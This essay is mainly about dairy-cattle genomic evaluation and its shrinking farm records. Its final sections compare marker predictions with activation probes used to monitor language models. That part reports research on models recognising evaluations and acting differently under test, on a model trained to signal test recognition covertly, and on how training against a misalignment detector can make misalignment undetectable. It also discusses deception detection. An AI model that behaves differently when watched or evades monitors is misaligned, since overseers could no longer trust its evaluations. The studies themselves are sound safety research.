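The supply of records has been shrinking. The table combines CDCB's figures for 2023, its 2025 figures from the *National Cooperator Database*, and national totals from USDA's *Milk Production* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herds on milk recording | 10,300 | 9,289 | −9.8% |
| Cows in those herds | 3.9 million | 3.79 million | −2.8% |
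| Lactation records added in the year | 3.2 million | 3.07 million | −4.1% |
| All US dairy cows | 9.38 million | 9.50 million | +1.2% |
| Share of cows on milk recording | 42% | 40% | |

Most of the fall in recorded herds is probably due to farm consolidation, in which some farms close or merge and others grow. USDA counted 24,645 licensed dairy herds in 2024 and 23,609 in 2025, a drop of 4.2%. If the previous year's drop was similar, the country lost 8.2% of its herds over the two years. At that rate, milk recording would have lost about 850 herds even if every surviving farm had kept recording. It lost about 1,010, so consolidation could explain more than four-fifths of the decline.

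Consolidation alone does not explain why fewer cows are recorded. The national herd grew by 114,000 cows while the recorded herd shrank by roughly 110,000 (the 2023 figure is rounded), so farms that don't record must have gained more than 200,000 cows. In 2025 those farms averaged about 400 cows, close to the average of 408 on farms that record.

Three million lactation records a year are still plenty for predicting milk yield in Holsteins. The decline is a greater risk for small breeds and for traits that only some of the remaining farms record.

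Genotyping has meanwhile grown quickly. The database gained 1.6 million genotypes in 2024 and 1.98 million in 2025, or 1.94 million by Carrillo's count of animals. The database passed 10 million genotypes in December 2024, and CDCB recorded the 13 millionth in June 2026. About 93% of the genotyped animals are female.

Genotypes and milk records cannot be compared one for one, because a cow normally needs genotyping only once but adds a record with every lactation. The genotypes also come from 76 countries, while the milk records in the table come from American herds. If a farm genotypes a heifer but never records her performance, she receives a prediction but contributes no data to improve or check it.

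### Why a farm might leave recording to others

A farm that records nothing can buy semen from the same bulls as its neighbours, at the same price and with the same published reliability. If a 400-cow farm stops recording, the effect on a reference population of hundreds of thousands is too small for its owner to notice. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because the owner saves the cost of recording and still benefits from everyone else's records. If enough farmers did the same, predictions would get worse for all of them.

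Farmers have mostly kept recording because they want the records for themselves. Milk recording helps them decide which cows to breed, treat or sell, and genetic evaluation then uses the same data. American recording began after the Babcock test of 1890 made it possible to measure butterfat, according to the University of Illinois' *Dairy sector boasts 100 years of successful herd data collection*. Buyers began paying for fat instead of weight, so farmers could no longer earn more by watering their milk and had a reason to find out which cows produced the most fat. Jared Hutchins, an economist at the university, attributes the system's survival to these private benefits, common data standards and farmers' control over how others use their data.

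The drawback of relying on a by-product is that farmers change their management for reasons unrelated to genetic evaluation. High prices for calves from dairy cows and beef bulls have led them to use more beef semen, and they also use more semen sorted by sex. CDCB's *Activity Report* explains that both trends leave fewer conventional inseminations for its fertility evaluations, and CDCB has had to review its models.

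Sensors may also weaken farmers' own incentive to use milk-recording services. A farmer whose milking equipment measures every cow daily and sends the results to an app has less need of a monthly recording visit. Reents and Rensing warn that this could break the traditional relationship between farmers, milk-recording organisations and breeders. They found that genomic selection had so far affected recording organisations less than breeding programmes, many of which had merged.

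### What CDCB's fees reward

Taxpayers used to fund the American evaluations through USDA. When CDCB began taking over in 2013, it introduced fees for genomic evaluation, which owners pay on top of the cost of the DNA test (Hoard's Dairyman, 2013). CDCB designed the fees to reward those who contribute the most, or the most valuable, data.

According to Carrillo, the basic fee for a female in 2026 is $8. CDCB deducts $4 if she was born in a US herd, $2 if the herd supplies milk records, and $1 each for conformation and health data.

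| Heifer's herd | Evaluation fee |
|---|---|
| Outside the United States and Canada | $8 |
| Canadian | $6 |
| US, shares no data | $4 |
| US, shares milk records only | $2 |
| US, shares milk, conformation and health data | $0 |

The credits depend on the data the herd contributes, not on whether the particular animal has been recorded, and CDCB recalculates them three times a year. The basic fee for a male is $200. A breeder whose US herd supplies all three kinds of data pays $25. A collaborating artificial-insemination company also pays $25, after a single credit of $175.

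For most farms the credits are worth little. Suppose a 400-cow farm genotypes 150 heifers a year. Sharing all its data saves $4 a heifer, or $600 a year, which is $1.50 per cow in the herd. That could hardly pay for a year of technician visits and laboratory tests. The credits may persuade a farm that already records its cows to share the results, but they probably won't persuade other farms to start recording. A farm that buys semen and genotypes nothing pays no evaluation fee, so the credits give it no reason to contribute.

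CDCB (2019) listed the same fees and credits for females, so they were already in place when the number of recorded cows fell between 2023 and 2025. In 2024 CDCB set up a task force to strengthen the incentives for farmers who provide data. According to *Workshop Brings Together Industry Collaborators* (Allen, 2025), how to explain the value of contributing data was still on the agenda in August 2025.

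A stronger version would charge non-contributors more for the products of other farmers' data, or withhold some of those products. *Data Ownership and Privacy in Dairy Farming* (Barton, Burchard and colleagues, 2025) discusses both options, and the group that wrote it included staff from CDCB and the national milk-recording association. Either measure would affect farms that want breeding values for their own cows, but a non-contributing farm could still buy a well-predicted bull's semen at the usual price unless the seller also charged it more.

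CDCB's income depends on genotypes. Service fees made up $10.3 million of its $10.8 million revenue in 2024. Revenue grew by 12.5% that year, mainly because of evaluations of foreign females, most of which are charged at the full rate (CDCB, 2026). Its budget can therefore grow while the supply of American milk records shrinks. CDCB spends the money on staff, computing and research, while farmers continue to pay for recording.

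### How France got farmers to pay for genotyping

French breeders were instead short of genotypes. They had records from many cows but had genotyped few of them, because the first chips were expensive. Boichard and colleagues put early genotyping at about 20,000 animals a year, mostly young males being considered for breeding and some of their mothers. That was too few to keep renewing the reference population.

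The breeding organisations set out to make genotyping useful enough for farmers to buy. In 2011 they opened it to farmers, who could use the predictions for every trait to choose among their own heifers. Higher volumes lowered the price, which attracted more farmers. According to Boichard and colleagues, a farm profits most when it breeds its best heifers to dairy bulls with sexed semen, so that nearly all their calves are female, and uses beef bulls on the rest.

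The genotyped heifers that stayed in recorded herds later supplied phenotypes, so farmers renewed the reference population while paying for something they wanted anyway. In most other species, the breeding programme has to pay for that renewal.

American farmers also genotype heifers largely for use in their own herds, but CDCB's credits reward a herd for supplying records. The French strategy was to attract farmers by making the genotype itself worth its price. This approach does not pay for records, and it works as long as the farms that buy genotypes also have their own reasons to measure their cows.

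### Should farmers sell their records?

The British geneticist Coffey (2020), in *Dairy cows*, expects the free exchange of records for breeding values to change. Genotypes were scarce in the early years of genomic selection, but now that genotyping is cheap, records for new traits are scarcer. Coffey concludes that a farmer should genotype every animal and "farm phenotypes for sale".

Some breeding companies collect data on their own farms or pay other farms to do so. Coffey calls these "phenotype farms" and suggests that their data may be worth more than their milk. A long contract to supply records might help a new farmer get a loan. In Australia, the Dairy Information Nucleus gathers records, including feed intake, from contracted farms that genotype their cows.

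The proposal makes the most sense for traits that are expensive to measure and have few records. For milk yield in a large breed, another record adds so little reliability that a buyer would have almost no reason to pay for it. A market in records would therefore support research farms and herds with special equipment before it supported routine milk recording. But breeders need routine records to see how a bull's daughters perform on ordinary farms.

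Who would buy the records depends on the country. Coffey points out that recording, evaluation and breeding are closely integrated in the Netherlands and New Zealand, so payment is mostly internal accounting. They are more separate in the United States, Britain and Australia, where evaluation centres and companies may have to compete for the same records.

### Could a few large farms replace national recording?

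Reents and Rensing consider a future in which breeders need far fewer recording farms. They estimate that three to eight genotyped cows with records provide as much information as one genotyped bull with 100 ungenotyped daughters. A useful reference population would then need only a small share of the cows now milk-recorded. Relatively few large, well-equipped farms could supply these cows, and a major breeding company could run its own evaluation separately from the national one.

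The reliability formula supports the first part of this argument. Just 65 farms with 2,000 cows each could provide 130,000 cows, enough for a reliability of 0.87 at a heritability of 0.30, but only 0.52 at a heritability of 0.05.

But the formula uses the number of cows without accounting for how similar their farms are. If all 65 farms house and feed their cows in much the same way, the marker effects may be less accurate for a small farm that grazes its herd. Gaddis, a CDCB geneticist, argues in CDCB's guide for farmers that data from more herds help evaluations account for different climates, housing and management. A bull might also have daughters on only two or three of the 65 farms, in which case the herd-sire effect could distort his result. A small network may therefore be enough to estimate marker effects but still be a poor test of whether the predictions hold on other farms.

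### Private data and pooled data

Companies already sell predictions based on data that their competitors cannot use. The April 2026 bull catalogue from Cogent (2026), a British breeding company, includes figures for feed efficiency, suitability for robotic milking and milking speed. STGenetics, an American breeding company, calculates these figures, which are exclusive to its group. CDCB has published an evaluation of milking speed since August 2025, based on 121,662 cows measured with milk meters from 11 manufacturers. Farmers can use CDCB's figure to compare Holstein bulls from different companies. Coffey notes that proprietary indexes do not allow such comparisons.

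Splitting the records also makes every company's predictions less reliable. Suppose three companies each have 50,000 recorded cows from the same breed. The formula used earlier gives these reliabilities if they work separately and if they pool their data.

| Heritability | Each company alone | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The European Holstein breeders who formed EuroGenomics faced this choice. They had been competitors, but Boichard and colleagues report that the United States and Canada together had a much larger reference population and more accurate predictions.

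Pooling is less attractive to a company that has spent heavily on a new kind of record, because its competitors would gain without paying. Dürr, who argues for a national database controlled by farmers, accepts that traits such as feed efficiency need a new business model to keep the data coming. Coffey largely agrees, although he expects companies to do much of the buying.

Sensor data are harder to pool than milk records. Dürr describes their growth as disordered, without common standards or quality assurance. Barton and colleagues note that manufacturers of milking equipment and farm software often collect data directly from the parlour under contracts that farmers may not fully understand. In Canada, Lactanet's *Moo'ving forward with Dairy Data* reports that many technology suppliers claim to support farmers' ownership of data but often fail to do so in practice. A farmer may legally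 own the data but have no easy way to send them to an evaluation centre.

CDCB acts as a steward for data that belong to farmers. In *Get to Know the Integrated System*, it promises never to sell the data or give third parties access without the farm owner's permission. CDCB describes itself as an independent third party, but the National Association of Animal Breeders, which represents artificial-insemination companies, fills three of its 12 board seats, and the association's representative chaired the board in 2025. Records providers, processing centres and breed associations also have three seats each, so the artificial-insemination companies cannot outvote the rest.

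This separation matters most when a prediction is wrong. A company that owns both the predictions and the only records that can test them can decide whether to run the test and whether to publish the result. With pooled records, a centre that does not sell the bulls can compare the predictions with the daughters' performance, even if the result is bad for a popular bull.

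## What happens to traits that few farms record?

Pooling data only helps with traits that farms measure, and the American national database contains far more records for some traits than for others. Carrillo gives these totals for April 2026:

| Trait | Records |
|---|---|
| Lactations | 111,985,543 |
| Fertility | 103,454,094 |
| Somatic cell score (udder health) | 75,446,884 |
| Calving ease | 41,089,957 |
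| Health | 13,870,277 |
| Residual feed intake | 11,922 |

There are about 9,400 lactation records for every record of residual feed intake, which is the feed a cow eats beyond what her size and output predict. The main reason is that some traits take more work to record than others. Routine milk recording supplies yields and cell counts, and farmers record calving and insemination dates because they need them to run their herds. An illness enters the database only if someone on the farm logs it. Feed intake is even harder to record, because most cows eat as much as they like from a shared mixed ration, so nobody knows how much each one eats.

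### Measuring what a cow eats

Feed makes up about half of a dairy farm's costs, and cows differ widely in how much they need. Khanal, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic evaluation of residual feed intake in US Holstein cows*, measured the feed intake of 2,538 cows at a research station owned by the breeding company STgenetics, using 84 electronic feed bunks. Among cows in their first lactation, the most efficient tenth ate 17.3 kg of dry feed a day and the least efficient tenth ate 23.3 kg, although the two groups did not differ in milk output or body weight.

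The feed intake records in the national database come from research herds. Staff measure each cow's intake every day for four to six weeks in mid-lactation, and also track her milk and weight (Parker Gaddis, VanRaden and colleagues, 2021, *Implementation of Feed Saved evaluations in the U.S*). By April 2021 this had produced about 7,200 records, which CDCB used to predict residual feed intake for 3.8 million genotyped Holsteins, with an average reliability of 18%. Reliability averaged 89% for twelve bulls that each had at least 50 measured daughters, but among bulls with milking daughters, only six of the top 100 for net merit had any daughter with a feed record.

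The first American study had even fewer cows, and its predictions were less reliable than theory suggested. *Including feed intake data from U.S. Holsteins in genomic prediction* (VanRaden, O'Connell and colleagues, 2018) used feed records from 3,965 cows, with an expected reliability of 19%. To check this, the researchers used the same cows to predict somatic cell score, for which they also had national data. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.39 with those from the national data, which implied a reliability of about 11%.

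### Why selection favours well-measured traits

Net merit weights a bull's prediction for each trait by the trait's economic value. When a trait has few records, its predictions stay close to the average. Bulls then have similar predictions for that trait, so it has little influence on their ranking even if its economic value is high.

VanRaden and colleagues estimated that the feed efficiency a bull passes on to his daughters has a standard deviation of 209 pounds of feed per lactation, but the predictions for young animals had a standard deviation of only 38 pounds. Each pound per lactation was worth about $0.34 over a cow's lifetime. A young bull predicted to be two standard deviations better than average would therefore gain about $26 in the index. If predictions were perfect, a bull two standard deviations better than average would gain about $140.

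In revising net merit, USDA (2025) distinguishes a trait's value from its actual influence. Residual feed intake accounts for 14.2% of the index when USDA weights traits by how much cows truly differ, but only 6.8% when it weights them by how much predictions for young bulls differ. USDA's example bull has a reliability of 96% for milk and 20% for residual feed intake.

Discounting weak predictions is sensible, since a breeder who took them at face value would often choose the wrong bull, but it slows progress. VanRaden and colleagues calculated that adding feed intake to the index at a reliability of 12% would speed up gains in lifetime profit by about 1%. At 75%, the average reliability of net merit for young bulls at the time, the same formula gives about 6%. Even the 1% was worth $4.5 million a year to American dairy farming, compared with a proposed $0.5 million to continue collecting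 the data.

Leaving a trait out of an index can also make the index look more reliable than it is. When net merit did not include feed intake, many bulls had a published reliability of 99% for the index. VanRaden and colleagues argued that none should have been above 88%, because the index ignored a cost that varied so much between cows. They wrote that adding important new traits would "expose previous ignorance about those traits".

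### How Holsteins became less fertile

Traits outside the index can also get worse. Milk yield and fertility have a negative genetic correlation, so genes for more milk tend to go with genes for poorer fertility. If breeders select only for milk, the expected change in fertility is the change in milk multiplied by this correlation, with both changes measured in genetic standard deviations. With an assumed correlation of −0.3, improving milk by three standard deviations would lower fertility by 0.9 standard deviations.

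Morton (2023), in *Temporal trends in estimated breeding values for daughter fertility*, used 33 million calvings and lactations from 1980 to 2022 to trace fertility in Australian dairy cows. Higher breeding values on the Australian scale mean that cows conceive sooner. The average for calving Holsteins fell from 111 in 1980 to 102 in 2013, and the decline had probably begun before 1980. Morton estimates that, by 2013, genetic changes had reduced the share of cows pregnant by the sixth week of the breeding season by 13 to 16 percentage points. Of the cows born in 1980 that entered the herd as two-year-olds, 61% were still there at six, compared with 39% of those born in 2015. Other factors may have contributed to that drop.

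Farmers were already selecting for fertility by culling cows that failed to conceive and often breeding replacements from those that conceived early. But this had little effect compared with the falling fertility of the bulls they used. In Jerseys, where selection for milk was probably weaker, the average fell only from 102 to 100 between 1980 and 2022.

Australia first published a breeding value for fertility in 2004 and included it in the national index. The effects took years to reach the herds:

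| Stage | Year |
|---|---|
| First published breeding value | 2004 |
| Average for bulls starts to rise | Bulls born in 2010 |
| Average for cows starts to rise | Cows born around 2012 |
| Herd average reaches its lowest point | 2013 |
| Herd average has recovered 3 of the 9 points lost | 2022 |

Bulls recovered much faster than herds. Those born in 2017 had regained six of the eight points that bulls lost between 1980 and 2000. Herds lagged because daughters of better bulls replace older cows only gradually. Some farmers were also still choosing bulls with poor fertility. At the pace of 2013 to 2022, herds would regain their remaining six points by about 2040, although the pace should increase as older cows leave.

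Morton's study describes trends, so it cannot isolate what caused the recovery. Publishing the breeding value probably helped, but fertility also gained weight in the index over the following years, and genomic selection arrived at about the time the bulls began to improve. Missing records don't fully explain the earlier decline either, since the database contains calvings from 1980 onwards. Nobody could have reconstructed these trends for a trait that had never been recorded.

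### When the records mislead

The first American economic index, in 1971, included only milk and fat. Fertility was added to net merit in August 2003, with 7% of the emphasis (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). Fertility then appeared to recover much more slowly than in Australia. By 2017, American Holstein bulls had regained only two of the 12 points they had lost since 1975, according to the analysis by Guinan and colleagues, cited by Morton.

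Part of that difference may come from the way CDCB calculated fertility. Farmers choose how long to wait after calving before inseminating a cow again, but the old formula assumed a wait of 50 days everywhere. By CDCB's conversion, every four extra days before pregnancy lower the daughter pregnancy rate by one percentage point. A farm that waited 20 days longer could therefore appear to have lost five points, although its cows were just as fertile. Comparing cows within the same herd removes some of this effect, but CDCB acknowledges in *August 2026 Evaluations* (2026) that the old system had attributed some management changes to genetics, which made fertility trends look flat or even declining.

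The timing of records caused another error. CDCB's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that more than 55% of bulls had a lower fertility prediction at every new evaluation between December 2023 and December 2024. A sound system should produce about as many rises as falls. The predictions probably fell because a bull's most fertile daughters got pregnant first, so his early records came mainly from them. CDCB now waits until daughters are 36 months old before using their records for the affected traits. It introduced this and other revisions in August 2026, after they passed Interbull's validation test.

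A trait can be included in the index and still not improve. Before these revisions, USDA expected selection on the 2025 index to raise cow conception rate by about 2.2 percentage points a decade but to lower daughter pregnancy rate by 0.2 points. The index gave fertility only enough weight to roughly offset the decline in pregnancy rate caused by selecting for milk.

### How a new trait enters the evaluation

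Before farms can record a new trait, they need a common definition of it. In France, professional hoof trimmers record hoof disorders while they treat the cows. According to Boichard and colleagues, the trimmers use a standard European list to record up to 14 disorders. France has published genomic evaluations for these traits in its three largest dairy breeds since 2023, and the Holstein index has included them since 2024.

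The evaluation could use the trimmers' records of work that farmers wanted done anyway. French geneticists have also found phenotypes in databases built for other purposes. Slaughterhouse records supply carcass traits, for example, and blood tests from a disease-control programme show which cows resist paratuberculosis, an intestinal infection. Farmers have genotyped so many cows that the main task is to find enough records of their traits.

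For a wide range of traits, Boichard and colleagues recommend a reference population of at least tens of thousands of animals, with the roughly 10,000 new animals each year mentioned earlier. That is a small population for traits with very low heritability. By the reliability formula, 30,000 recorded animals give a reliability of about 0.33 when heritability is 0.10, but only 0.12 when it is 0.026.

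The lower figure is CDCB's estimate for resistance to diarrhoea in calves, one of two calf-health traits it introduced in August 2026. The other is resistance to respiratory disease, with a heritability of 0.022. CDCB began evaluating cow health in 2018, and researchers then applied similar methods to calves. They chose these two illnesses because they are the most common and had the most records. They used animals aged 3 to 60 days for diarrhoea and 3 to 365 days for respiratory disease.

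Cole (2025) explains in *Genetic Tools for Healthier Calves* that a calf scores 0 if the farm recorded the disease and 100 if it did not. The researchers required every calf to have a known sire and used only the first case of illness. They needed healthy calves for comparison, so they counted a calf as healthy if it had no recorded illness but came from a herd that had recorded illness that year. This works only if farms log illness consistently, because a calf whose illness nobody wrote down counts as healthy.

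After these checks, CDCB had about 263,000 records for diarrhoea and 768,000 for respiratory disease. According to Cole, a trait then moves from research through pre-production work and validation to routine evaluation. The researchers published their methods in a peer-reviewed journal. According to CDCB's *Calf Health* (2026), the results cover only Holsteins and Jerseys, and reliabilities for diarrhoea among active Holstein bulls range from 3% to 96%. CDCB does not include new traits in its lifetime merit indexes at launch, but it expects to add these two at the next revision.

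A shortage of records can delay this process for years. In the Canadian study *Recording of calf diseases*, van Staaveren, Hyland and colleagues found that the share of milk-recorded farms logging calf diarrhoea and respiratory illness rose from 2.6% in 2009 to just 11.1% in 2020. They also found places where data could get lost between the farm and the evaluation database, and called for clear definitions of each disease.

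### Predicting a phenotype from milk

If a trait is too expensive to measure directly, geneticists can try to predict it from something cheaper to measure. The leading example is methane, a greenhouse gas that cows mostly breathe or belch out. Milk laboratories already run infrared tests that record the full pattern of light the milk absorbs, called its spectrum. The spectrum reflects many components besides fat and protein, and some of these vary with the cow's diet and digestion. Researchers measure methane from a small group of cows, fit an equation that relates it to their milk spectra, and use the equation to predict methane from other cows' spectra.

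Equations that predict methane from milk spectra can provide phenotypes for far more cows than have been measured. *Sequence-based GWAS reveals genes and variants associated with predicted methane emissions*, a French study, applied several such equations to 1.2 million spectra from 359,856 Holsteins. One of the equations came from just 299 measured cows of seven breeds. The number of predicted phenotypes is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone knows about methane. If an equation is wrong for a certain diet, all the cows on that diet get wrong phenotypes.

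The breeding value now depends on two predictions, one of methane from milk spectra and one of that predicted methane from genetic markers. More spectra improve only the second. As with bulls compared between countries, the reliability for true methane cannot exceed the square of the genetic correlation between predicted and true methane. If that correlation is 0.7, a published reliability of 0.80 corresponds to only 0.39 for true methane, and no number of spectra could raise it above 0.49.

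Feed efficiency is a measured example of this limit. Heifers are easier to test than milking cows because testers do not have to account for milk, and Khanal and colleagues had feed records for thousands of them. But the genetic correlation between residual feed intake in heifers and in first-lactation cows was only 0.42. Heifer records alone therefore could not predict a cow's feed efficiency with a reliability above about 0.18, however many heifers the company tested.

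The methane equations have varied widely in reported accuracy. The equation from 299 cows explained 60% of the variation in measured methane. Another equation used in the French study explained 88%, but it came from an experiment that rotated cows through four treatments, which may not represent ordinary farms. When Frizzarin, of the Irish agricultural agency Teagasc, tested an Irish equation on new data, it explained only 14% of the variation, with a typical error of 79 grams a day. These results show why an equation needs testing on cows that had no part in developing it, although they don't measure how much accuracy any one equation lost, because the equations and test conditions differed. *Combining short-term breath measurements to develop methane prediction equations* fitted its equations to 1,822 spectra from 235 cows and kept a separate validation set to test them.

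An equation that predicts individual cows poorly can still be useful for selection, provided a bull's daughters do not all share the same error. Canada already publishes a methane evaluation based on milk spectra, and Narayana, Malchiodi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a national genetic evaluation for methane emission in Holstein cattle*, found that cows with better breeding values emitted less methane. *Development of genomic evaluation for methane efficiency in Canadian Holsteins* projects a cut of 20% to 30% by 2050 in herds that select for the trait. Whether farms achieve this depends on the link between milk spectra and methane holding through decades of selection.

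Methane emissions can change without a matching change in milk. *Methodological guidelines* (2022) tested equations on cows given a feed additive that reduces methane but barely affects milk composition, which leaves an equation based on milk with little change to detect. Selection could create a similar problem if it favoured cows with low methane predicted from their milk but no lower actual emissions. The predictions from their milk spectra would improve steadily, and only new methane measurements would reveal the error.

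Sensors could make direct measurement cheaper. The milk meters behind CDCB's milking-speed trait measure it directly by timing the flow of milk. Other devices still need calibration. ICAR's 2026 conference programme includes a system that uses 3D cameras to measure feed intake on commercial farms, and a test facility for "sniffers", which measure methane near a cow's head. The cameras do not weigh the feed, so the system's developers still need cows whose feed someone has weighed.

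## What in AI corresponds to the marker prediction and to the cow's record?

Dairy breeders can judge a bull by his daughters' records or by a prediction from his DNA. Developers of large language models such as Claude, Gemini and Llama can likewise observe how a model behaves or predict its behaviour from measurements of its internal workings. Internal measurements are most appealing where a model's outputs could mislead, for example if it behaved well only while someone was testing it.

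### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations change with the text, while the weights used to compute them stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who runs the model can read its activations exactly, but they come with no explanation of what they represent.

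A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, and record the model's activations for each. They then fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this standard linear form.

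One simple method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the weights. Suppose an imaginary model has only three activations:

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of dishonest replies | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Average of honest replies | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Weight (the difference) | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | |
| New reply A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
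| New reply B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

Reply A scores 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52, by the same arithmetic that gave the calf Otto +220 kg. The midpoint between the two groups' scores is 0.24, so a probe with that threshold flags A and passes B.

### Matching the parts

| Dairy breeding | AI development |
|---|---|
| Marker counts from a calf's DNA | Activations while a model processes text |
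| Estimated marker effects | The probe's weights |
| Genomic prediction | The probe's score |
| Reference population, with genotypes and records | Labelled examples of behaviour, with activations |
| Daughters' later records | Later observations of what the model did |
| Parent average, which uses no DNA | A prediction from the text alone |

No one appears to have published this comparison between probes and marker predictions, so it needs testing. The closest published comparison is a LessWrong essay, *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, which likens training AI models to breeding dogs. It is about how training shapes behaviour and does not discuss genomic prediction or probes. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra uses evolutionary biology as a model for her field. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) describes genomic prediction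 in humans as machine learning that can predict a trait without explaining the mechanisms behind it.

Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, much as a marker accompanies a gene. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it.

Evaluation centres check that genotypes improve on predictions made from pedigree alone. The equivalent check for a probe is to compare it with a classifier that reads only the conversation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors that used activations did not consistently outperform those that used only text.

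A genomic prediction describes a whole animal, while a probe usually scores one reply or conversation. So to compare two models, a developer has to run both on the same prompts and combine many scores.

### Watching, choosing and training

Developers can use a probe to monitor a model, to choose between finished models, or to train one. A monitor scores conversations while people use the model and alerts someone to suspicious ones. A linear probe on one layer takes almost no compute to run, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026).

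MacDermott (2025), in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses an invented example to distinguish choosing from training. A developer has a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model. This takes between five and six attempts on average.

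If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. The test in the example is easy to circumvent, so training would probably make detectable misalignment undetectable. MacDermott presents this as an intuition, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment. It argues that developers should train on some signals and hold others in reserve.

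Selecting models by a test helps less when aligned models are rare or the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the test's error rates, which requires models already known by other means to be aligned or misaligned.

Breeding resembles choosing between finished models, because a breeder selects calves without altering them. But the selected calves become the parents of the next candidates. An AI developer does something similar by building the next model from the one that scored best, or by reusing its training method.

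Selecting repeatedly with the same signal repeats its errors, a problem that MacDermott's single round does not show. Suppose the developer tests the 18 passing models again. A second test with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the share of aligned models from 50% to 90%. Running the original test again would leave the share at 50%, since any misaligned model that passed it once would pass again. Canadian breeders had this problem with the sons of Shottle, whose predictions all shared one error.

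### Training can change what a probe reads

A calf's DNA does not change in response to the genotyping chip. A breeder would have to edit the markers to do the equivalent of training on a probe. Otto's brother Bruno had one copy of marker 1, which has an estimated effect of +100 kg. Editing in a second copy would raise his prediction from +60 to +160 kg, but his daughters would probably give no more milk, because the marker itself usually has no effect. Training on a probe could go wrong in the same way if changing the activations is easier than changing the behaviour.

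Training that doesn't use the probe can also make it less accurate. Barez and colleagues report that a probe fitted at one checkpoint, a saved version of a model during training, performs worse when researchers apply it to another. Genomic predictions erode in a similar way, but in dairy cattle only the association between marker and gene changes, because marker 1 is the same position in every animal's DNA, however many generations pass. In AI the meaning of the measurement can change too, since activation 1 need not represent the same thing in two versions of a model.

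### Models can recognise a test

A cow does not give more milk because she is being tested. Her owner may treat her better during the test, but records from many herds reduce that bias. A language model, however, may itself distinguish a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from ordinary use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A slightly weaker probe, which generalised better, classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in four deception-testing sets as test-like. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same internal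 distinction in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Another approach is to ask the model whether it was being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this with two versions of Claude after they had completed an interaction. Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who counted only those would have thought that awareness was declining.

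Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal signals could reveal when it recognised an evaluation without saying so. They needed to know which prompts the model had taken for a test, so they trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of answers to ordinary users. When the model was told in its instructions that it was not under evaluation, the rate fell below 1%.

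The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66, and the best versions of two other methods reached 0.72 and 0.63. The probe worked fairly well on ordinary conversations, at 0.79, but was close to chance on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness. The sign mostly tracked exam-like questions, which should be among the easier cues to detect.

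Researchers disagree about how much this awareness affects behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress stated awareness of a test. The model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in some scenarios. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on what reasoning models did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Even a small effect matters if it is largest in the situations developers most want to test.

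### Deception is harder to record than milk

A milk meter directly measures the trait that breeders want to improve. Some AI behaviour is almost as easy to record, such as whether an agent deletes a file without permission. Deception is harder to record because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples confidently labelled as honest or deceptive needed to evaluate a detector.

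Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without attempting to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play outside may have learned just that whining gets it let out. A poker player, however, bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. An observer who sees only that someone was misled can't tell these cases apart.

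The same difficulty arises with AI models. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and added that the correct answer would help build a bioweapon. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer, which a simple rule would label as deception. But it frequently explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which a model intent on deceiving the user would be unlikely to do.

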